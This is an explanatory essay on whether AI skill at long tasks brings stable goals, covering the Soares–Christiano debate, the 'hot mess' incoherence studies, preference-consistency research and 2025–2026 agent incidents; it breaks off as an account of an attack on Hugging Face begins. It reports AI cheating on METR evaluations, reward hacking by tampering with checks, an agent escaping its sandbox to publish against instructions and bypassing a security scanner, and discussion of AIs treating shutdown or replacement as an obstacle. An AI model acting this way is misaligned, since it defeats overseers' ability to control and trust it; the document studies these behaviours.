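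One commenter doubted that this holds in general, since a good chess coach could probably write instructions that would let someone beat the commenter at least once. Short general advice can replace a huge tree of moves, but mainly against a weak opponent. Soares's argument is about tasks for which general advice is not enough.

He admits that he gives even less support for the fifth step. It rests on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. Similarly, Soares expects an AI that has learned to overcome obstacles to pursue a tangle of things that went along with success in training. When its developers try to shut it down, they become another obstacle. (His "sharp left turn" is a separate argument, about whether alignment survives a rapid gain in capability.)

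If alignment research is a long, hard task full of surprises, AI would become good at it and difficult to correct at the same time, because both would come from the same persistence. But the argument allows for degrees of persistence, so the weak but useful agents that Christiano has in mind are still possible.

### Whether the mildness of early models was evidence

If wanting and skill at long tasks arrive together, nobody should have expected a language model of 2023 to want much, so the fact that it didn't was no evidence against Soares. The researcher Steven Byrnes, reviewing Soares's post in December 2024, wrote that people worried about AI were relieved that language models did not try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, while investors regretted it and wanted someone to fix it. Byrnes argued that to the extent that developers satisfied the investors, they would remove the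 reason for relief.

This defence gets weaker as AI improves at long tasks, as Christiano argued in the comments under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He wrote that models were already handling longer tasks, so their failure to want things should count as some evidence against the view. He asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do without wanting things. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster.

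Another reader answered with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Researchers would train a model only on text from before about 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the kind of indirect answer that alignment researchers later invented, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Soares did not expect the next models to manage this. The test doesn't really answer Christiano, because it measures whether a model can have a deep and original idea. A model could pass it without showing any sign of goals, or fail it while stubbornly pursuing some simpler aim.

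### Wants that a prompt can change

Christiano's main objection was that Soares's definition doesn't capture the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous. Suppose someone asks a language model how to achieve X, given the latest obstacle, and a simple program carries out its suggestions. The combination steers towards X despite obstacles, so it wants X by Soares's definition. But if someone asks for Y instead, it will steer towards Y just as well. Whoever writes the prompt decides what it wants, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk rest on the assumption that people can't control or test what an AI wants. Christiano accused Soares's side of switching between the two meanings of "want".

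Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended Soares against a commenter who claimed to be able to plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. Bensinger agreed that someone can plan for X without wanting X, and said Soares agreed too, but he doubted that anyone could do the planning without wanting anything at all. He argued that the commenter was answering the question because it served other goals, and that an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals as well. This comparison is not very persuasive, because humans already have lasting goals before anyone asks them a question, and the two sides disagree about whether a language model has any.

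Another commenter used chess to argue that long-range planning can exist without broader goals. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board, because it has no model of the room where the game is played. The example shows that planning skill can be confined to a narrow domain, but it is less reassuring about an AI that runs a company, which has to understand the people who might interfere with its work.

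Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, asked why people couldn't just query the system again whenever something changed. Training also doesn't have to reward the system for distant results. Suppose developers want an AI to achieve something over six months. A person could review an hour of its work at a time and rate the actions by how much they seem to help. An AI trained this way would be far more likely to want good ratings for its next action than any particular state of the world six months later. Greenblatt granted that it might perform worse than an AI trained on the final results, but noted that training on distant results is very expensive.

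He compared such systems to corporations, which often reach long-term goals through people who don't care about those goals. An employee may care only about finishing this week's work, while a manager keeps redirecting that work towards the company's plans.

In 2023, language-model agents got much of their ability from imitating human text, and engineers supplied the rest by writing programs that determined when the model planned and what it pursued. Greenblatt thought the reassuring property could be lost if most of the ability came instead from large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and so strengthens whatever produced them. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to train their agents, so his argument is less reassuring now than when he wrote it.

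The system around the model also matters, as Tallinn had pointed out to Karnofsky with his "master" program. One commenter under Soares's post argued that such combined systems work better when they can remove more obstacles themselves, so developers will keep giving them more freedom to act. Eventually a system could become dangerous even if nobody has trained a neural network with goals of its own. Coherent agency might then arrive earlier than tests of the model alone would suggest. However, a goal that engineers have written into an ordinary program is much easier to find and change than one that a network has learned in training.

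### Design and planning

The argument may not apply to work that involves little contact with the world while it is under way. One commenter accepted Soares's reasoning for planning, where the world keeps interfering, but not for designing a rocket or a tiny factory. A model might produce the whole design at once. Human engineers would then build a prototype, discover what they had left out of the specification and ask for a new design, so the model would never have to keep anything on course. Some bad designs might fool the engineers, but nothing in the process would strongly favour such designs.

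The commenter thought a large enough network might do by intuition what humans do by reflection, but said Yudkowsky would consider this implausible, or at least not the natural way to build such a system first. Good designers try an idea, see how it fails and try another, either in their heads or at the workbench, and this process already consists of meeting obstacles and finding ways around them. Another commenter worried about any oracle that could design a working fusion plant, since it would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans much as an agent does.

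Leading models now usually reason at length before answering a hard question, and often abandon one approach for another, which fits Yudkowsky's description of design better than the idea of a single sweep. But the obstacles they meet are mostly faults in their own drafts, and working around a flaw in a proof doesn't require resources, secrecy or influence over people. A LessWrong commenter guessed that whether AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and depends heavily on the world. If the commenter is right, alignment theory could be fairly safe to automate even though running an AI company would not be.

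### What Kokotajlo defended

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who took Soares's side in the thread, defended a more limited claim. He agreed that an AI would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt asked for and its thoughts were open to inspection. But he said it would still want things, and that Soares's title claimed only that ability correlates with wanting. He argued that people should first accept this correlation and then discuss whether the wants will be visible and controllable.

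Kokotajlo thought that language models already wanted things to some degree when given suitable prompts and a program that let them act. He thought people would be "in pretty good shape" if AI systems' written reasoning remained faithful to their thinking up to human level and beyond, because people could then use those systems to solve the remaining problems while watching for plots. He expected trouble once systems became clever enough, or training changed them enough, for the written reasoning to leave out what mattered.

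Put this way, the argument is more convincing, but it no longer shows that the window is short, because a system that openly wants what its prompt asks for could do a great deal of alignment research. Soares's side also needs to show that the system's goals will differ from the ones people intended, which is the fifth step, and that people won't notice and correct the difference in time.

Byrnes listed several ways that wanting might not lead to disaster. An AI could want to finish a long task but also want to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity could be strong enough to win when the two conflict. A coherent agent of this kind could arrive early and still accept correction. Developers might also be able to design the desire to finish the task so that it never makes turning on them look attractive, though Byrnes doubted that the known methods would work well. Or people could decline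 to build AI that completes long tasks alone, despite the commercial pressure to do so.

### Three rival predictions

The dispute leaves three predictions about AI that can finish long, hard tasks. Suppose a company gives an agent three weeks to move its customer records to a new system, and automatic checks score the result.

Christiano's and Greenblatt's objections suggest that an agent could be persistent only within its assigned task. It works around crashes and missing files, perhaps in ways nobody authorised. If the company changes the assignment, the agent drops the old one and carries nothing of it into its next job. Such an agent can still do serious harm during the three weeks. But because its goals don't outlast the task, the window could stay open however long the tasks become.

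One commenter under Soares's post tried to turn this into a forecast, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The commenter was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But nobody agreed on how to measure "tool-like", and another commenter said that question was almost the whole disagreement.

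Christiano thought that strong training was more likely to produce an agent that pursues reward, because a system that earns high reward in many settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. Such an agent would move the records properly if that were the easiest way to pass the checks, tamper with the checks if that were easier, and behave the same way in its next job. Kokotajlo thought this sounded like an even stronger version of Soares's position, but Christiano expected the tendency to grow with general competence, whatever the length of the task. An agent that seeks reward in every job has a stable goal, so it counts as coherent, although its developers would have a good idea of what it wanted. How soon such an agent appears would depend on how intensively developers train their systems.

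Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI agents to have stable goals across tasks. In their view, training produces these goals by accident, and an agent pursues them whenever it can, in unrelated jobs and under different prompts. It may do a task such as moving records perfectly and still treat its own replacement as a problem to solve. If such goals develop along with skill at long tasks, the critical period for alignment ends soon after AI becomes able to do the most valuable research.

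Human behaviour gives some support to more than one of these. A commenter observed that many personal goals come and go without people trying to preserve them, like a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner still wants money and status after the business closes.

The agents that worked on long tasks in 2025 and 2026 provide a first test, but good behaviour on a single task can't distinguish between the predictions. An agent with hidden stable goals might also finish its assignment and stop, if it expected its developers to retrain it for doing anything else. A more informative test would be to watch the same model across unrelated tasks, change how it is scored, and see what it does when it has reason to believe that nobody is checking.

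## The view that powerful AI stays inconsistent, and what the measurements show

Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI to become more single-minded as it gets better at hard tasks. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, instead suggests in his "hot mess theory of intelligence" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If he is right, AI could become very capable, and perhaps transform the world, without settling on a goal. It could still do a lot of damage, but the damage would be unintended, like that of an industrial accident.

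### The hot mess thesis

Sohl-Dickstein questions an assumption he finds in most work on misaligned superintelligence, that a very intelligent AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. When a language model misbehaves, it has usually done something ill-conceived that a slightly different prompt would have changed, and it is almost never pursuing a clear goal over its instructions. He also argues that acting only to advance one goal is a severe constraint, which gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

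To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters sorted the list by intelligence. Six others sorted it by coherence, based on how well a single fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

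He calls this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. He also suggests that people may find clever things harder to understand. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, even though we can explain less of the crow's behavior.

Simple things also have fewer ways to be inconsistent. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, but it would be odd to conclude that it pursues goals better than a person does. The list of organisations may also be biased, because an organisation that is neither clever nor well run is unlikely to become famous enough to be included. Leaving such organisations out could make intelligence and coherence look opposed even if they are unrelated in organisations generally.

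Even if the survey were right, powerful AI would not necessarily be harmless. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* broke the argument into premises to reject it. One premise was that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Humans are a clear counterexample, since they dominate the planet despite their inconsistency.

Sohl-Dickstein notes that the capability an agent applies to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. Suppose one agent has a capability of 100 and uses half of it coherently, while another has a capability of 1,000 and uses a fifth of it coherently. The second is less coherent but applies 200 units to its goal, compared with the first agent's 50. Growing incoherence therefore protects people only if coherence falls faster than capability rises, and rankings can't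 show whether it does.

He does see one advantage in incoherent AI. Its faults are obvious throughout its development, whereas a supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the goal conflicted with human interests.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues measured how AI models behave instead of relying on opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they gave models the same tasks many times and compared their mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, but a single wrong goal is a less likely explanation if the mistakes vary between attempts.

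They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how widely its separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from variance.

For example, suppose that two coding agents attempt a task ten times each, and that ten automatic tests check every attempt. Agent A always fails the same two tests. Agent B also fails two tests per attempt, but the failures are spread out so that each test fails in two of the ten attempts. For any one test, bias² is the square of the share of attempts that fail it, and variance is that share multiplied by the share that pass. Averaging over the ten tests gives:

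| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The agents fail equally often, but only Agent A has a consistent fault.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. These are models from 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the results may not hold for current ones. The tasks were:

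- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions;
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which agents fix real faults in software and automatic tests check the repairs;
- safety questions about such things as whether the model would accept being shut down or having its goals changed.

The study collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, it also varied the examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three attempts each, so those scores reflect sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

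### Reasoning length, scale and repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model worked, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. They measured length by how long the model reasoned or, in coding tasks, by how many actions it took. They consider this their most robust finding, and it held for every frontier model and every kind of task they measured. In an extreme case, which they picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. A model with a settled wish to keep running should have answered more consistently, although a model's answers about being disconnected may not match what it would do.

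Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those with more and those with less than the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

This control helps, but the correlation could still come from the questions rather than the model. On many questions, a short plausible argument can reach only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can reach any of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more, regardless of who made them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model more incoherent. Indeed, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

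Scale had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.03 and 0.05. The larger model has much less total error and varies less between attempts, yet its error-incoherence is 63%, compared with 25% for the small model, because its consistent mistakes have shrunk faster than its variance. Hägele and colleagues found roughly this pattern on the hardest questions.

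Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence. In the experiment, o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and its answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. In theory, averaging doesn't change bias and divides variance by the size of the group. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.04 and lowers error-incoherence from 80% to 50%.

This affects how long inconsistency will last, since a developer who can afford several attempts can build a more consistent system from the same model. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its first attempt and try again. But it could draft a plan many times before taking the first step.

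### A model trained to pursue a goal

The researchers also wanted to know whether a model that learns to pursue a goal gets better first at having the right goal or at pursuing it steadily. They built a toy version of the problem. Imagine looking for the lowest point in a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A simple program can find it by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. Their valley had four dimensions and the height

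f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is the current position, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the valley's shape.

They recorded 20,000 of the program's walks, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained small networks, built like language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as strings of digits. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each trained network then generated a 2,048-step walk on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Each predicted step determined the position used for the next prediction, so errors carried forward.

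In this setting, bias is how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the valley, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions. If powerful AI develops the same way, developers can expect systems that pursue roughly the right goal unsteadily, which is far less frightening than systems that pursue the wrong goal well.

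The experiment only weakly supports that expectation. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the smaller networks missed the bottom of the valley because they were unable to reach it, not because they were inclined to go elsewhere. Every network also learned by copying a program that always had the right goal, so none had a chance to pick up a wrong goal, which could happen to a system trained by reinforcement learning.

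### Whether inconsistent errors mean inconsistent goals

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence". Most people would take an incoherent agent to be one that lacks a steady purpose, but the researchers measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but this is no reason to think it won't pursue goals contrary to ours. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

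A single pass-or-fail test illustrates the problem. If an agent fails the test in a share *f* of its attempts, its error is *f* and its variance is *f*(1 − *f*), so its error-incoherence is 1 − *f*. An agent that fails 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 10%, while one that fails 1% of the time has 99%. With many tests, the score also depends on how the failures are spread, but the example shows why a high score alone isn't a sign that an agent is confused.

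RobertM also thinks the researchers emphasised the scale results that suited them. As Gemma 3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He also rejects a theoretical argument from Hägele and colleagues, who note that language models are dynamical systems and that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. His rebuttal, which he had Claude Opus 4.5 write, is that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, but training finds them anyway because it is not a random search.

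One of the researchers replied to RobertM's post, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed other kinds of coherence that they hadn't studied, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. A revised version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

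Coherence within an attempt matters a great deal for the timing question. Suppose an agent adopts a different harmful plan on each of thirty attempts and carries out every one faithfully. Its errors vary widely between attempts, but it meets Carlsmith's condition on execution, which requires an agent to stick to a plan once it has one. High error-incoherence is therefore some evidence against goals that persist across attempts, but much weaker evidence against an agent that could do serious harm in a single job.

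The measure also pools failures with different causes. A coding agent might lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, delete a database without checking whether anyone is using it, or notice that risk and go ahead because it weighs the risk badly. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanisms behind their results, and those mechanisms affect how long inconsistency will last. If most of it comes from lost information, better memory might remove it within a few generations of models, and coherence could arrive suddenly. If it comes from complexity itself, as Sohl-Dickstein's argument implies, it should last longer.

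The researchers stress that their findings are also limited when training rewards the wrong thing. They divide bias into how far a model's behaviour departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they believe the second part was negligible. The researchers worry that this part will come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly. A more capable model varies less and follows its training objective more closely, so the remaining error comes from the flaw in the objective.

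Christiano's reward-seeking agent, for example, would tamper with the checks more reliably as it improved. Hägele and colleagues therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend. They expect AI failures to look less like the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for and more like accidents, such as an AI getting distracted by French poetry when it intended to run a nuclear power plant. They don't claim this about goals that developers trained for by mistake. Their method also can't measure hidden or open-ended goals, because calculating bias requires a known right answer.

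### Preferences that grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what models prefer and found that more capable models appear to have more coherent values. This seems to contradict the hot mess thesis.

The researchers made models choose between pairs of outcomes from a full set of 510 in 30 categories, including jobs, recreation, power-seeking and self-preservation. They then tried to fit a utility function to the choices, which works only if the preferences aren't circular. The models' choices were mostly free of cycles and stable when the researchers repeated the questions, and larger models were more consistent.

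Mazeika and colleagues also examined whether models treat gambles as expected utility theory requires. If a model's utility is 10 for one outcome and 2 for another, an even chance of either is worth 6, so the model should prefer that gamble to a certain outcome worth 5. They concluded that language models develop value systems of their own and that adjusting the models' outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

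If this is right, today's models may be closer to coherent agency than their varied mistakes suggest, because the same ranking of outcomes would guide their answers across many subjects. But Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy. They think it is better to test whether a model's values carry over to new cases.

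To test this, they turned outcomes from the same set into seven-step "value ladders", with the original statement as the fourth step. The steps above it have more of whatever makes the outcome desirable, and the steps below have less. An invented example is a ladder that starts with a treatment that slightly eases an illness and ends with one that cures it. A model that prefers the fourth step to some other outcome should also prefer the fifth step to that outcome, since the fifth is better than the fourth.

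Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and people reviewed them. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check whether each step improved on the one below, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders. They asked each model to choose between every step and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder statement over one outcome at each of the seven steps. A curve passed only if it never fell from one step to the next. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest.

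| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning improved consistency at every model size, and that the largest model was not the most consistent. Even the smallest model with reasoning on was more consistent than the largest with reasoning off. This is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found about long reasoning, because their main result compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same model, while Ajayi and colleagues compared a model that reasons with one that doesn't. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, they too mostly saw a small improvement.

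A model fails the ladder test if it chooses the fifth step 48% of the time after choosing the fourth 50% of the time, even if its curve otherwise rises steadily. But a model that never chooses the ladder statement passes, because its curve is flat. Ajayi and colleagues knew that strict monotonicity alone could mislead, so they added measures of the overall trend. The GPT-5.4 figures also cover only one model family, and OpenAI's training may explain some of the smaller models' consistency. The figures are therefore evidence against the idea that consistency always rises with size, but they are compatible with a broad rise from the weakest models to the strongest.

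Both studies depend on hypothetical choices. A model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but ignore that ranking when doing a task. It could also be very persistent at a coding task even if it answers questions about distant outcomes inconsistently.

### How context changes a model

A coherent agent would also have to keep the same goals when its circumstances change. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps the manner of an assistant during long coding work, which is related but easier to measure. Volunteers donated 57 real sessions with coding agents. At various points in a session, the researchers copied the conversation so far, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the questions never disturbed the work. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

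After the filler, a model asked about its favourite programming language would typically say it had no preferences, but after hours of coding it might name Python and explain why. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after real coding than after filler. The change often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily with the length of the session. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the history of this particular session was not the cause.

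Ding and colleagues do not claim that a model has a lasting identity or that any hidden state has changed. A model that admits to liking Python has not acquired a new goal, and people also speak more freely after a day's work together. The change was also easy to reverse, which may be more telling. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored its usual manner in nearly all the models the researchers measured. This fits Christiano's point that whoever writes the prompt has a lot of control over what a language model does.

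Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that context can also change how often a model misbehaves. They rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B up to seven times, then gave it an opportunity to misbehave, for example by opening an answer key it was not allowed to read. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from reading the answer key.

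A model with settled values about cheating would have behaved much the same in both cases. One form of further training reduced misbehaviour by about 16 percentage points on identical conversations, although the trained model also misbehaved less after neutral replies. The results come from one model, but they show that an AI's conduct can depend on how its last few attempts went and that developers can change this.

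### How consistency can rise and fall at once

These findings are compatible because one concerns preferences and the other concerns errors. An AI that schedules deliveries for a warehouse might rank safety above speed and speed above cost whenever anyone asks, but still make different scheduling mistakes each time it faces thousands of conflicting orders. A better model might rank outcomes even more consistently and make fewer mistakes. If training removed its consistent mistakes first, the remaining ones would look more random. Its preferences would then be more coherent, but its error-incoherence would be higher.

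A commenter under RobertM's post distinguishes two kinds of coherence. "Relative coherence" is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to bring many things together towards some task. The commenter thinks Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do vastly more today. Sohl-Dickstein's raters may have been judging something like relative coherence. Danger depends more on absolute coherence, which has probably risen in AI systems, since they can now finish much longer software tasks alone.

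Inconsistency could give people longer to correct AI systems in two ways. The systems might lack goals that last from one job to the next, and so have little reason to resist correction. Or they might have lasting goals but pursue them too erratically to succeed, so people would be relying on mistakes that developers are working to remove. Measurements of error-incoherence mostly concern how reliably models carry out tasks. Evidence about models' preferences bears more directly on whether they have lasting goals, and it is mixed.

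Developers are also likely to make AI more consistent on purpose, because customers don't want a system that behaves differently whenever someone rewords a request. Jhaveri and colleagues list several methods that already do this, such as training models to ignore irrelevant changes in a prompt or to keep a stable character. They expect long tasks to give developers another reason, since an agent that responds steadily to setbacks will finish more of them. They note that consistency training can strengthen harmful traits as well as good ones.

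In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed treating intelligence and coherence starting to rise together as a warning sign of dangerous misalignment. If developers deliberately train for consistency, both will probably rise together as a result, and we will no longer be able to use the sign to tell a model that has become dependable from one that has acquired stable goals of its own.

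## What long-running AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Soares predicted in 2023 that AI would start to want things as it got better at long tasks. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the length of software tasks that leading models could finish rose from about an hour to more than half a day, and some agents worked on their own for days. Several agents went beyond their instructions, and some attacked real companies. Investigators have read what many of these agents wrote while they worked, which gives some evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve.

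### The length of task AI could finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

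| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable figure |

The figures show a steep rise, but they aren't exactly comparable. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, after it had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and in March it corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. Each estimate is also very uncertain. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

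A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model might take forty minutes to finish a task that takes a person twelve hours. Soares's argument is about tasks full of surprises, which are not quite the same as long tasks, so a twelve-hour horizon on self-contained coding tasks only partly tests it.

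### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol looked for hidden tests and for source code that contained the expected answer.

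METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the figure exceeds 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If it excludes attempts that involved cheating, the figure is 71 hours.

The same attempts can give very different answers. For example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person twelve hours. It succeeds honestly in 8, fails in 6 and cheats in 6.

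- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 8/20, or 40%, so the 50% horizon is below twelve hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14/20, or 70%, so the horizon is above twelve hours.
- If METR discards the cheating, the rate is 8/14, or 57%, so the horizon is slightly above twelve hours.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, that length is beyond any task METR has set, and a small change in the data can change the estimate greatly. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

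METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measure of Sol's ability. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

The gap between the estimates matters more for the timing question than the estimates do. The lowest reflects how well Sol does tasks in the way its testers intended, while the highest reflects how well it gets a pass by any means, so the gap would be small if Sol rarely cheated on long tasks. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions probably affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model. But misunderstanding can't explain all the cheating, because METR (2025) found in earlier work that models knew they were going against their users' intentions and did it anyway.

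### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked, but this model often kept going.

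In one case, OpenAI set the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a way of adjusting the learning rate that improved significantly on earlier results. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the challenge's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the challenge's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its result. Earlier models had given up on this step.

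The model seems to have had no goal here beyond finishing the job as the challenge defined it. Two of its instructions conflicted, and it followed the one that required getting past a barrier. The result was also good research. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one submitted by Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its problem in private submissions and tried to obtain their solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and told the user what it was doing, which a model with a secret aim would have had good reason to hide.

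After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore have come from forgetting a rule rather than from pursuing a different goal. Hägele and colleagues had left open whether this kind of information loss causes inconsistency. OpenAI's result suggests that it causes at least some inconsistency, and that developers can reduce it.

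OpenAI also added a monitor that watches a whole run, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each one looks harmless. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These are the company's own findings, and no outside group has checked them. But they suggest that people could still correct this model after it had started doing original research.

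### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Agents were told that any other method would count as failure. But the benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

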